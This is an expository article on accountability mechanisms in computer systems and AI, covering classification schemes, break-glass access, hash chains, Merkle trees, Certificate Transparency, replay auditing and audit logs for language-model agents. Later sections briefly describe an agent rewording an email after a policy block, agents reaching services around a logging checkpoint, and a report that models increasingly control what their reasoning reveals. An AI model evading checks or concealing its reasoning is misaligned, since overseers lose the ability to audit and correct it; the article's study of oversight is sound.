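# Dimensions of Accountability Mechanisms in Computer Systems and AI

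## What accountability means in computing and how its mechanisms are classified

In computer science, accountability is a way of enforcing rules after the fact. Passwords, firewalls and access controls stop people and programs from breaking the rules in the first place. An accountability mechanism leaves the forbidden act possible but attaches a consequence to it, usually by keeping a record that lets someone detect the breach, trace it to a culprit and impose a penalty. Most working systems combine both approaches. In 2012, the computer scientists Joan Feigenbaum, Aaron Jaggard, Rebecca Wright and Hongda Xiao proposed classifying accountability mechanisms by time, goals, information and action. Their scheme has since appeared in the literature on artificial intelligence, where engineers often cannot specify in advance what a system should do.

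### Why prevention is not enough

*Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life* (2011), by Feigenbaum, Hendler and colleagues, describes how a doctor could get emergency access to a patient's records at another medical practice. That practice's access controls normally shut out everyone who does not work there, as the patient would want. In an emergency, the doctor gives the practice a medical ID and a brief description of the situation. The practice opens the patient's records to the doctor for a limited time, logs the ID and description, and audits the log periodically. A doctor caught inventing an emergency faces legal and professional penalties, which should deter abuse. Engineers call this break-glass access, after the pane that people break to reach a fire alarm.

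Ordinary access control fails here because the permission depends on a fact that software cannot check. The same paper gives a military example, in which a rule bars people with only "secret" clearance from top-secret documents unless their life is in danger and someone with top-secret clearance approves. No access-control system can verify the danger, so it refuses access, and the user has to work around it. In an accountable version, a colleague with the higher clearance could grant temporary access remotely, after a warning that the access is exceptional and with a written reason for the log.

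Health networks use such procedures today alongside preventive controls. HealtheConnections' *Break the Glass Emergency Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) sets out the rules of one health information exchange, a network through which care providers share patient records. Users may open records without the patient's consent only in a medical emergency, and an organisation that does not routinely manage medical emergencies cannot use the procedure at all. This eligibility rule is a preventive control, and it reduces the number of users whose honesty the exchange has to check afterwards.

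There is some evidence that the arrangement changes behaviour. In *From Legislation to Practice*, a case study of break-glass access in healthcare, user logs indicated that the feature kept more unauthorised people away from genetic reports. However, a count of accesses doesn't show which ones were justified, so someone has to read the reasons given for them.

Besides emergencies, prevention also falls short when a person has to see the data before anyone can tell whether the use is lawful. Under the American doctrine of fair use, a researcher may copy a journal article for a small research group but may not send it to the whole university, and nobody can decide whether or how to use an article without first reading it. Digital-rights management, the software that restricts copying of e-books, songs and films, puts the same limits on researchers and pirates. Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright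 (2011) point out in *Towards a Formal Model of Accountability* that rights holders cannot distinguish the two in advance. Print publishers never had to, because they sold books without locks and sued large-scale pirates, whose business left a money trail. Wiretapping raises a similar difficulty, because an officer may need to look at internet traffic to find out whether the people at either end are American citizens, and so whether the law requires a warrant.

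Search engines and social networks hold a great deal of personal information, and until people agree on what counts as appropriate use, no one can write a complete policy for a machine to enforce. Restricting access may also address the wrong concern. In *Information Accountability*, a talk on web policy, Weitzner (2007) said that people care about how others use their information, not who has access to it.

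Sometimes prevention would work but require too many resources. Websites publish a robots.txt file listing the pages search engines should not index. Nothing enforces it, but the site's access logs show which crawlers fetched which pages, and the owner can block an offender or complain publicly. Banks often check the signature on a small cheque only if a customer disputes it.

In *Usable Security* (Communications of the ACM, 2009), the computer scientist Butler Lampson argued that burglars are deterred by the risk of jail rather than by locks. A burglar can get through the front door, but the chance of jail, though small, is large enough to make burglary unprofitable. Lampson suggested that computers could work the same way, by accepting risky inputs only from parties who can be punished, keeping good audit records, and controlling access fairly loosely.

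How far this carries over depends on whether the violation can be undone. Lampson calls the ability to undo an action the financial system's main security tool, and a bank can reverse a payment. A hospital cannot undo a doctor's unauthorized look at a diagnosis, so break-glass access relies more heavily on deterrence, which works only if someone can identify the culprit. Copyright is harder still, since Feigenbaum and colleagues concede that pirates have often defeated the watermarks meant to track digital copies. They also see a drawback to monitoring, since people do not want a system to record and inspect their every mouse click, but it is unclear how anyone could prove compliance with a privacy policy without such a record.

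### Policies, violations and an anonymous shopper

In their book-length survey *Accountability in Computing*, Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright (2020) use "policy" for the rules that say how participants in a system should behave. In the medical case, the policy is that outside doctors may open the records only in a genuine emergency. A violation is an event that breaks the policy. A principal is a participant to whom the system attributes actions, and it may be a person, an organisation or a program. Inside a computer system, principals are pieces of software that may represent people, so one person can appear as several principals. Evidence is whatever helps to show what a principal did, and it can support or refute an accusation. For example, an accused doctor might produce credentials proving that the policy allowed the access.

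The survey also distinguishes an accountable system from an accountability mechanism. People take part in the system for their own purposes, such as treating patients or sending messages. The mechanism exists to record, detect, attribute, judge or punish violations. The records network is a system, and its emergency log is a mechanism.

Accountability does not always require knowing who everyone is. The survey gives the example of an ordinary card payment. Jane pays in a shop with a card that belongs to her neighbour Mary. Mary has not reported it stolen, and the purchase is within her spending limit. The merchant swipes the card, enters the price and receives an approval a few seconds later. From that moment the law obliges the card issuer to pay the merchant, whatever dispute later arises between the issuer and Mary.

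In this exchange, the merchant wants to be paid the price of anything that leaves the shop, the customer wants to owe no more than that price, and the issuer wants some customer to owe it at least as much as it owes the merchant. None of these conditions depends on who stood at the counter, so the sale goes through properly without anyone checking. The issuer does have Mary's name on file, and if she refuses to pay, somebody will probably ask about Jane. The example shows only that a merchant can count on the money without identifying the customer, and that there can be several answers to who is accountable, for what and to whom, even in a single transaction.

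### Three definitions

Computer scientists have not agreed on what "accountability" means. Feigenbaum and colleagues declined in 2020 to add another all-purpose definition, quoting an earlier author's remark that "There are enough already!" Three existing definitions cover most of the disagreement.

Lampson defined accountability in 2005 as the "ability to hold an entity" responsible for what it does, whether that entity is a person or an organisation. The definition requires an ability and a target, but leaves open who has the ability, whether they have a right to it, whether a judgment must come first, and what holding someone responsible consists of. The 2020 survey notes that the definition omits judgment and sanctions, which is true but a little unfair to Lampson, because the abstract of the talk it comes from, Lampson (2005), in *Accountability and Freedom Slides*, states that accountability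 "means that you can punish misbehavior" and lists fines, dismissal, ostracism and jail.

Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, approach accountability as political scientists, focusing on states and bodies like the World Bank. For them, accountability implies that some actors have a right to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether they have met their responsibilities, and to impose sanctions if they have not. Both the standards and the authority of the parties must be generally recognized as legitimate. A state that uses force on its own initiative to stop another's misconduct constrains that state but does not hold it accountable. Nineteenth-century states that bargained over tariffs did not hold each other accountable either, because they had taken on no prior obligations by joining a common institution.

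Grant and Keohane also distinguish prevention from accountability, as security engineers later would, using examples from the American constitution. The president's veto is a check because it stops a law from taking effect, while impeachment is an accountability mechanism because it judges and sanctions conduct that has already happened. Accountability mechanisms always operate afterwards, but the expectation of a sanction can restrain people beforehand, as it can with the doctor tempted to browse a stranger's records.

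Their definition does not address whether anyone can exercise the right. A hospital may have full authority to discipline its doctors, but it has no means of holding them accountable if it keeps no log of what they opened. A hacker who empties a snooping doctor's bank account in revenge has the means to punish the doctor but not the right. Engineers care about the hospital's missing log, and Feigenbaum and colleagues find it unclear why a computer scientist would be interested in a right that nobody has the technical ability to use. They also object that the political definition seems to assume that everyone has a lasting identity known to whoever judges them, which is often false online.

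In 2011, Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright offered a working definition in which an entity is accountable with respect to a policy if, whenever it violates the policy, there is some non-zero probability that it "is, or could be, punished". Punishment here roughly means that the violator ends up worse off because of the violation. The definition does not require a judge, a right to punish, an identified culprit, or even anyone knowing that a violation took place. In some auctions, for example, a bidder who misstates what an item is worth to them can end up worse off as a result without anybody noticing the misstatement.

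Accountability also does not require punishment in every case. Police may ignore minor crimes during a long investigation to avoid revealing their surveillance, but Feigenbaum and colleagues still consider the petty offenders accountable because the police could have punished them.

This definition's breadth is also its weakness. Taken literally, "non-zero" would make a doctor accountable who had a one-in-a-million chance of being discovered, and the doctor would be right to ignore that risk. The paper acknowledges this problem and leaves open whether the threshold should be something like one half. Another objection concerns the word itself. The political theorist Richard Mulgan holds that accountability at its core means that some authority calls a person to explain their conduct, and a silent loss in an auction involves no explanation. In response, the paper suggests that "deterrence"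 might be a better name for the general idea, and says the framework would still be useful if people reserved "accountability" for cases with identified actors and an active punisher.

The broad definition is the most useful of the three for sorting mechanisms. It covers the shop, the auction and the hospital, so the differences between them can be classified. Grant and Keohane's definition is more useful to a patient who wants to know whether anyone will ever answer for a breach.

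### From the 2011 papers to four dimensions

The classification was first used to compare rival approaches. In 2011, Feigenbaum and colleagues surveyed technical work on accountability and arranged it along a spectrum with three parts: gathering and presenting evidence of a violation, judging that a violation has occurred, and punishing it. A typical legal process goes through all three in that order. Many of the computer protocols they looked at covered only evidence and judgment. Some gave a participant lasting, digitally signed proof of what a peer had done, and others let an auditor assign blame. Any penalty was left to someone outside the system.

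The fuller scheme followed within a year. The project's page at DIMACS, a Rutgers University research centre, titled *Accountability and Identifiability*, lists it as a thirteen-page Yale technical report, "Systematizing 'Accountability' in Computer Science", in a version dated 17 February 2012. Xiao, then a graduate student in electrical engineering at Yale, had joined the three earlier authors. A project poster from that November, *Accountability and Identifiability* (Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright, 2012), shows a longer time line that runs from prevention through detection, evidence and judgment to punishment, with the violation marked on it. The poster justifies concentrating on the stages between violation and punishment on the grounds that they are more closely tied to identity. *Open vs. Closed Systems for Accountability* (Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright, 2014) took up that relationship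 separately.

Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, summarised the 2012 scheme for readers interested in AI. According to Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook on the ethics of AI, the report sorts recordkeeping under three headings, and the heading "time and goals" contains two separate questions. Taken apart, they give four dimensions:

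- Time: when does the system keep records?
- Goals: what sorts of policy violations should the records capture?
- Information: what does anyone learn about the violations and the violators?
- Action: what, if anything, do people do on the basis of the records?

Kroll has two reservations about the scheme. The first is that it assumes a concrete policy, but accountability can exist without one. An overseer may judge case by case whether a system's behaviour was acceptable, so that a policy emerges from the decisions. This matters for AI, which people often use for tasks where nobody can state the rule, such as recognising objects in images. It matters a little in the hospital too, where the meaning of "emergency" may well depend on what the auditors have accepted. The second reservation is that keeping records achieves little if people ignore them, never see them or fail to act on them.

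The monograph of December 2020 kept time, information and action as its headings. By then the time line had six stages, because the violation had become one of them. Applied to the doctor, they look like this:

| Stage | In the break-glass case |
|---|---|
| Prevention | The practice's ordinary access controls keep outside doctors away from its records |
| Violation | A doctor claims an emergency that does not exist and opens a record |
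| Detection | An auditor notices that something is wrong |
| Evidence | The practice can show others the medical ID and the stated reason |
| Judgment or blame | A court or professional body finds that the doctor broke the rule |
| Punishment | The doctor suffers a legal or professional penalty |

Detection and evidence are closely related but should be distinguished, because a practice may be quite sure that someone abused the procedure and still have nothing that would convince an outsider. The monograph's survey of mechanisms further divides evidence into evidence for use within a system and evidence that external parties will accept, then turns to blame and punishment. The framework is still being discussed. *Accountable Software Systems*, a report by Könighofer, Kroll and colleagues on a research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, lists a talk by Feigenbaum under the monograph's title.

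### Two meanings of time

In Kroll's summary, "time" means when a system makes its records, while in the monograph it means the stage at which a mechanism acts, somewhere between prevention and punishment. The monograph also describes a spectrum "of accountability goals", in which a goal is a stage to reach, such as producing evidence, whereas a goal in Kroll's summary is a kind of violation to catch.

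The two readings can classify the same mechanism differently. The practice logs access when it grants it, before anyone suspects a violation and even if the doctor is honest and none ever occurs. Kroll's reading therefore places the log at the moment of access, while the monograph's reading places it at the evidence stage, after violation and detection. Both descriptions are correct, and an engineer needs both because evidence used at a late stage usually has to be recorded early.

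The readings differ more sharply on the auction, which punishes a dishonest bidder without keeping any record of dishonesty. Kroll's question about when the system keeps records therefore has no useful answer, while the monograph can easily place the mechanism at the punishment stage. Kroll's version suits mechanisms built on logs, but the monograph's covers every mechanism that meets the 2011 definition of accountability.

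### Break-glass access on the four dimensions

In Kroll's sense of time, the practice makes the record at the moment of access and as a condition of it, since the doctor sees nothing without giving an ID and a reason. In the monograph's sense, the arrangement spans the whole spectrum because the log supplies evidence, the audit detects violations, and the penalties punish them. An eligibility rule like the one at HealtheConnections adds prevention.

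The log addresses only one violation, the use of the emergency procedure when there is no emergency. From only an ID and a reason, an auditor could not tell whether a doctor with a real emergency read more of the file than the treatment required, or passed the contents on a week later. The practice's own staff can also misuse the records without using the emergency procedure, which would leave no trace in this log.

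The information the auditors receive is which medical ID opened the record and what reason its holder gave. This is far more than Jane's merchant learns about Jane, but it isn't enough for a judgment. The reason is the doctor's own account, so to check it the auditors would have to compare it with something the doctor did not write, perhaps the admission records of the hospital where the treatment took place. The ID identifies only a credential, which someone else may have borrowed.

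The action is a periodic audit, followed where necessary by legal and professional penalties. These penalties are not automatic. An auditor has to read the entry, someone has to decide that the emergency was false, and an employer, a court or a professional body has to impose the penalty. If the practice stopped auditing, its log would still record every ID and excuse, but it would no longer deter dishonest doctors.

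## When records are made and how they are protected

An auditor who doubts an entry in the break-glass log also needs records made before and after the access. The rule that the doctor may have broken could date from years earlier, and the evidence that there was no emergency may turn up weeks later. All these records need protection, because a log is poor evidence against anyone who could have edited it.

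### Before, during and after operation

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself shortly after launch. A software routine had crashed while converting a number to a format too small to hold it, first on the backup computer and almost immediately afterwards on the main one. The guidance software treated the resulting bad data as a real change of course and swung the nozzles as far as they would go, which tore off the boosters. Flight data could establish this sequence, but not why the routine was running. It was meant to keep the rocket balanced on the ground, and engineers had left it on in case of a short launch delay. According to Kroll, the inquiry found that nobody had analysed or fully understood that decision, and attributed responsibility to several groups, from programmers to project managers.

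Kroll later argued for keeping records of such decisions, which Kroll called traceability. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) holds that records should establish how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. Engineering standards have similar aims. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes a technical report under which each element of a software product "establishes its reason for existing", and a principle from NIST, the American standards institute, that links security-relevant actions to whoever the system was acting for. The paper objects that such records include no assessment of whether the reason was good. The Ariane routine also had a reason for existing, but that reason no longer applied after lift-off.

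Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, apply the idea to the models behind chatbots. They imagine a bank whose assistant steers a customer towards a mortgage that the bank's own underwriters later find unsuitable. The bank's investigators would need records from three periods:

| Period | What the bank should have on file | Question it answers |
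|---|---|---|
| Before operation | Which model the bank chose, the data it trained the model on, test results, approvals and waivers | Why did the assistant work this way, and who accepted the risks? |
| During operation | The version and instructions in use at the time, changes to settings, traces of the conversation | What happened, and when? |
| After the complaint | Who handled it, what evidence they consulted, what they decided | Did anyone break a rule, and what did the bank do about it? |

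Some of these records are useful only in combination. For example, the bank needs to have recorded both when a change to the assistant was approved and when it went live to tell whether the approval came first. The periods also overlap, because a company may retrain a model already in service, and each round of training needs its own design records.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Agents* that investigators cannot add details that nobody captured, or strengthen a log's protection after the event. Engineers therefore have to decide what to record and how to protect it before anything goes wrong.

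### Chaining entries together

The standard protection starts with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces hashes of 256 bits. The same file always produces the same hash, while changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows how to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can serve as a fingerprint of the file.

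In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers one log entry together with the previous fingerprint. If Xᵢ is the i-th entry, H the hash function and ‖ the joining of two strings, the rule is

Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ)

with some fixed starting value for C₀. Suppose the medical practice's log has eight entries, and an administrator rewrites the doctor's excuse in the third. The new entry no longer matches C₃. Since C₃ went into C₄, C₄ into C₅ and so on, the edit affects every hash up to C₈.

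The administrator can make the chain consistent again by recomputing C₃ to C₈, which takes a fraction of a second. Removing the last two entries is even easier, because the first six form a valid chain on their own. Both changes can be detected if someone outside the administrator's control has kept a copy of the original C₈. The chain therefore makes it possible to protect a whole log by protecting one short string.

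The open-source library that Ojewale and colleagues published with their proposal writes each event in a model's history as one line of a file, with a SHA-256 hash of the event and the previous hash. A checking function recomputes the chain and reports the first mismatch. This detects an edited or deleted line in the middle of the file, but not if someone who controls the whole file rebuilds the chain from the altered line onwards. Their fuller design accounts for this with digital signatures and outside services that record the state of the log at a given time.

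Checking a hash chain can also take a lot of data. To confirm that the third entry belongs to the log, an outsider who trusts C₈ needs data for every entry after it. That is a small amount in a log of eight entries, but in a log of 80 million, the proof for a randomly chosen entry contains 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes at 20 bytes each.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, keeps such proofs tiny by hashing the entries in pairs. Each of the same eight entries has its own hash, h1 to h8. The log's operator joins h1 and h2 and hashes the result to get h12, then does the same for the other pairs. The operator combines the new hashes in the same way until only one remains, called the root.

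```
                     root
              /                \
         h1234                  h5678
        /     \                /     \
     h12       h34          h56       h78
     / \       / \          / \       / \
   h1   h2   h3   h4      h5   h6   h7   h8
```

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies the entry and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor then does four calculations:

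1. Hash the entry to get h3.
2. Join h3 and h4 and hash them to get h34.
3. Join h12 and h34 and hash them to get h1234.
4. Join h1234 and h5678, hash them, and compare the result with the root.

If the entry differed by one letter, h3 and everything computed from it would be wrong. The auditor does not see the other seven entries.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree below the root, and each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. A log of eight entries (2³) therefore needs three hashes, and a log of a billion entries (slightly less than 2³⁰) needs about thirty, which take up less than a kilobyte with SHA-256.

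The tree also lets an auditor check that a log has only grown. Suppose the auditor saved the root, h1234, when the log had four entries. That hash is still part of the larger tree, so the operator only has to supply h5678. The auditor joins the two, hashes them and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had altered, removed or inserted anything among the first four entries, the two would not match.

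The calculation is slightly longer when the old log doesn't fill exactly half of the tree. If the old log had three entries, its root was the hash of h12 and h3 together. The operator now supplies h3, h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor uses h12 and h3 to rebuild the old root, and all four to rebuild the new one. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *RFC 9162*, a specification for public logs, specifies that such proofs need at most one hash more than the number of levels. It also requires one byte in front of single entries and a different byte in front of pairs before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a hash from inside the tree as a log entry.

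### A log that nobody has to trust

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log built on a hash tree for cases where nobody trusts the organisation that keeps it. Clients send events to the organisation, which signs the tree's new root after each one and returns it to the client as a commitment to everything in the log so far. Auditors can demand proof that a particular event is still in the log, or that one commitment is consistent with an earlier one.

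The log's protection depends on clients and auditors as well as on mathematics. Clients have to pass their commitments to auditors immediately, because otherwise a dishonest client could later agree with the log's operator to roll back the log and start a different version of history. At least one auditor has to be incorruptible. Every commitment also needs some chance of an audit, because an operator who knows that nobody will ever check a commitment can tamper with the events it covers.

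Crosby and Wallach tested their design on four million real log entries from thirteen departmental servers, replayed twenty times to make 80 million. The proof for a random event was about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain. On a single processor core, the program could add 1,750 events per second, far more than the ten per second the servers produced. Digital signatures took more than 80% of the running time, and moving them to other hardware raised the rate to 10,500 events per second. The tree added 13.6 gigabytes to the 14 gigabytes of log, roughly doubling the storage.

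When an auditor asked about recent events, which were still in memory, the program produced 8,600 proofs per second. It produced only 32 per second for events scattered across the whole log, because it had to wait for the disk. Hardware has improved since 2009, so these speeds are out of date, but the proofs are small because of the shape of the tree, which does not depend on the machine.

The same design lets the operator delete records and prove that the deletion was allowed. A hospital, for example, may have to keep some data and destroy the rest. Each branch of the tree carries a summary of what lies beneath it, such as whether it contains any event flagged as important, and the hashes cover these summaries. The operator can then discard a branch and prove that it held no flagged events. In a test that kept only the events from one server, this removed 98% of the events and 95% of the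 tree. After a deletion, the operator can no longer produce proofs that involve commitments from the deleted stretch, so auditors have to check those commitments beforehand.

### Certificate Transparency

The largest public use of these trees is in web security. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it relies on a certificate, a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to the bank's domain. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. If one issues the bank's certificate to the wrong party, by mistake or under attack, an impostor can pose as the bank, and the bank might never find out.

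Certificate Transparency, which dates from 2013, puts certificates in public logs. A certificate authority submits each new certificate to one or more logs and receives a signed timestamp, and browsers can refuse certificates that come without one. A bank can watch the logs for certificates in its name that it never ordered. Laurie and colleagues state that the logs make wrongful issuance detectable but do not prevent it. They leave the response to existing procedures, such as revoking the certificate or removing the authority from the browsers' list of trusted authorities.

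The log's operator is accountable too. Anyone who holds a signed timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log, and if the operator cannot provide it, the timestamp is evidence against the operator. The tree is essentially Crosby and Wallach's, but it handles incomplete levels differently.

Laurie and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this arrangement. A dishonest operator can show one version of the log to some clients and another to the rest. Both versions can pass every test, since each has a valid tree with a valid signature, so clients can detect the deception only by comparing roots with each other. The specification leaves that comparison to other mechanisms. Although the system's mathematics is meant to make trust unnecessary, they conclude that clients have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

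Running the logs has been expensive. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) describes the experience of Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that issues more certificates in one day than existed in 2013. It kept its logs in databases of 7 to 10 terabytes, each covering six months, at a cost of nearly a million dollars a year. One test log failed when it reached the database software's limit of 16 tebibytes. Clients trying to read entire logs also repeatedly overloaded them, even though the system depends on people reading the logs.

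To avoid delaying certificates, the original design also let an operator issue the signed timestamp immediately and add the certificate to the tree later, usually within 24 hours. Until then, the only evidence was the operator's promise to add it. Several important logs missed the deadline, and browsers can stop trusting a log that does so. In a newer design, which the engineer Filippo Valsorda suggested in 2023, the operator holds each submission briefly, adds a batch to the tree, and only then issues the timestamps. The operator also publishes the tree as ordinary files that are cheap to store and copy.

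Aas announced that Let's Encrypt would shut down its older logs in February 2026, and Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now lists them as former logs. In November 2025, DeBlasio wrote in *Discussion* on behalf of Chrome's team that the team was increasingly comfortable dropping its requirement for one log of the older type.

### Checking behaviour by replaying it

The owner of a domain can recognise a bad certificate in a log on sight, but it is harder to tell from a long record of a computer's messages whether the computer behaved correctly. Early designs for networks of computers mostly avoided this problem. Xu (2026) recounts in *Distributed Security* that they assumed a machine either worked or had completely failed, while later designs had to cope with machines that send false information.

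PeerReview, which Andreas Haeberlen, Petr Kouznetsov and Peter Druschel presented in 2007, reruns machines' work to deal with those that misreport what they did. Each machine keeps a hash-chained log of every message it sends and receives. With each message it sends a signed copy of its latest hash, which commits it to its history up to that point. Other machines, acting as its witnesses, collect these signed hashes from the recipients, so a machine that keeps two versions of its log will eventually have signed two hashes that do not fit on one chain.

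The witnesses also fetch the log. Starting from a saved state, they feed the recorded incoming messages into a reference copy of the program and compare its output with the messages the machine sent. Any difference is evidence that a third party can confirm by repeating the calculation. A machine that does not hand over its log is only suspected, because it may be slow or disconnected, and it can clear itself by answering.

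PeerReview guarantees that witnesses eventually detect any fault that affects a correct machine and link it to a faulty machine, with evidence that the faulty machine cannot refute. It also guarantees that a correct machine can always defend itself against a false accusation. However, it does not detect a machine that copies private data if the messages that machine sends to correct machines match the reference program's.

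PeerReview's overhead comes from signing messages, storing logs and having each witness repeat the work. Every machine needs at least one honest witness, which is guaranteed only if it has more witnesses than there are dishonest machines in the system. In a large network, this soon adds a lot of overhead. Operators can reduce it by accepting a high probability of detection instead of certainty. PeerReview has been applied to a network file system, a peer-to-peer email system and a system for distributing data to many recipients, so it is not limited to one kind of program.

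Replay works only if the program is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always lead to the same outputs. Language models usually are not, in part because they choose each word partly at random. An operator can handle this by recording the random numbers or turning the randomness off, but the output can still vary because of rounding. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and occasionally this changes a word. On a busy server, the order can depend on how many other users' requests the machine is processing at the same time, which a single user's log would not record.

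Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated both the problem and a remedy in September 2025. They gave an openly available model the same prompt 1,000 times with randomness turned off and got 80 different answers. When they rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the other requests, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

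A witness can replay a model exactly with the same model, the same software, and hardware that does arithmetic the same way. An outside auditor of a commercial model rarely has all of these, because most leading companies do not release their models. When the model acts as an agent, reading web pages and querying databases, the log must also contain everything it received, since a web page may change before the audit.

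In PeerReview, a reference program defines correct behaviour, so replay can identify any departure from it as a fault. The bank's mortgage assistant has no such program, so even a perfect replay would establish less. Replaying the conversation on the same model can confirm that the bad advice came from that model and that nobody altered the transcript, but it would not reveal the advice as bad, because the model would give the same advice again.

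### Records of what AI agents do

AI agents make the record harder to keep, because they send emails, delete files and make payments, often through other agents. Nian and colleagues, whose paper appeared in April 2026, start from an agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service and sends an email on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed confidential information. For an auditor to reach a defensible finding, they argue, the system needs five properties:

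- Action recoverability: the log covers the actions that matter, in enough detail to reconstruct them.
- Lifecycle coverage: it includes the surrounding steps, such as retries, approvals and handovers between agents.
- Policy checkability: it contains what an auditor needs to decide whether the agent followed a given rule.
- Responsibility attribution: it connects the action to everyone and everything behind it, from the user through the agent to the tool.
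- Evidence integrity: an auditor can detect later changes.

For the third property, an auditor who applies a rule to a log can reach one of three conclusions: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the log has too little information to tell. If the rule requires prior approval for a tool and the log has no field for approvals, the conclusion is always the third, however many entries the log has. Nian and colleagues prove this formally and admit that it isn't a deep result. It is still the most practical point in the paper, because someone has to choose the log's fields before the first dispute.

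They support their case with three sets of results. The first is a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, which found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. Nearly two thirds involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The scan did not measure how well anyone could audit the projects, but it is indirectly relevant because a tool that an attacker can manipulate is unlikely to leave a trustworthy record.

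A program called Aegis sits between an agent and its tools. It checks each call against a policy, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person, and it signs and hash-chains a record of every decision. Over 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no more than 23.1 milliseconds, while the model itself typically takes between one and thirty seconds. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its records usually identify the program that made the call, but not the whole chain of people and agents who asked for it.

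The third set deals with missing logs. Nian and colleagues adjusted the word choices of several cooperating agents so that each left a faint statistical pattern in its text, which an auditor with the right key can detect. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87% of word fragments to the right agent. When all identifying labels were removed, agent-level attribution was only 21.5 to 24.5%, against 0 to 4.2% for other methods. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17 to 25% of the time, so attribution without labels is too unreliable for assigning blame, unless the measure is stricter than a simple share of correct answers.

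Nian and colleagues acknowledge that all three tools come from their own research group, and nobody in the study audited any system from beginning to end. The timing result is the most convincing, because the delay is so small that it could be several times longer in practice and still not matter. This weakens the argument that proper logging would make agents too slow.

Their integrity scale runs from 0, for a log that anyone can change unnoticed, through append-only and hash-chained logs to 3, for signed logs. The library from Ojewale and colleagues would be at level 2 and Aegis at level 3. A signature lets outsiders verify a log without relying on the system that produced it, but whoever holds the signing key can still sign two different histories, as a dishonest operator of a certificate log could. When the operator is the suspect, level 3 is therefore enough only if outsiders also keep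 copies of the hashes.

The two proposals cover different periods. Ojewale and colleagues propose recording the history of the model, including training runs, deployments, and who approved something or waived a rule, and why. An organisation can use the log to enforce its procedures, for example by requiring an approval on file before any deployment. Companies that will not share their logs can publish signed references to individual entries, so that a hospital can check which model its supplier delivered without seeing the training data. Nian and colleagues propose recording what an agent does once it is running. Someone investigating the confidential email would probably want both records.

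Guidance from an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 divides up the work of keeping and protecting records. Agent developers should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected, and give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them. Deployers should protect the logs from tampering and use them to raise alerts. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating layer should keep their records consistent. The guidance also reflects Google's concern that logs attract attackers, since they may contain sensitive user information. Some of this is already law, for instance in the EU's rules on automatic logging for high-risk systems.

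The reasoning in these records is becoming less complete. In "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

### Intact logs that are incomplete or false

Hashes can show that nobody has changed an entry since it went into the log, but not that the entry was true. If a doctor records an emergency that never happened, a Merkle tree will preserve the false entry. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious client can fill their log with garbage.

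Missing entries can be just as misleading. In a variation on the email case, Nian and colleagues suppose that a policy check blocked the agent's first email, and the agent then reworded it, tried again and got a person's approval. A log that shows only the database query and the final email makes this look like a routine task. An auditor also cannot easily tell whether a step never happened or was not recorded.

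Even an accurate and complete log does not establish cause. Ojewale and colleagues concede that their audit trails show the order of events but not whether one caused another. If the bank changed its assistant's instructions on Monday and the customer received bad advice on Tuesday, someone still has to find out whether the change caused the bad advice.

The best way to prevent missing entries is to make the action depend on the record. The doctor cannot open the file without an entry in the log, a browser can reject a certificate that has no timestamp, and Aegis intercepts each tool call before it takes effect. This covers only actions that pass through the checkpoint, and an agent that can write and run its own code may be able to reach the same service without going through it.

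Detecting false entries requires a second record, kept by someone with no reason to tell the same lie, such as the hospital's admission records in the doctor's case. In PeerReview, both the sender and the receiver log each message, so neither can deny it alone. If the two collude, they can both leave it out, and the witnesses will catch them only if the missing message affects what they later send to an honest machine.

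## Which violations the records are meant to reveal

An auditor with an intact and truthful log still needs a rule to compare it with. Some rules define a violation precisely, while others require judgment, and some violations leave no trace. Designers therefore have to decide which violations they want to catch before they choose what to log.

### A violation as a property of a sequence of events

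The formal definition that Feigenbaum and colleagues proposed in 2011 starts from a trace, a finite sequence of events in the order they happened. Each event belongs to the principal who performed it. A violation predicate V is a condition on traces. If a trace T meets V, every trace that continues T must also meet it. An event e is a violation if T does not meet V but Te, the same trace with e added at the end, does. The principal who performed e is the violator.

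When a doctor opens a record without an emergency, V becomes true and stays true. A later apology or fine only affects what happens to the doctor. Because V cannot become false again, a rule has to allow for second chances from the start. If the practice lets doctors give their reason up to a day late, the violation has to be defined as missing that deadline. If it were defined as opening a record without a reason, a reason given that evening would have to undo it.

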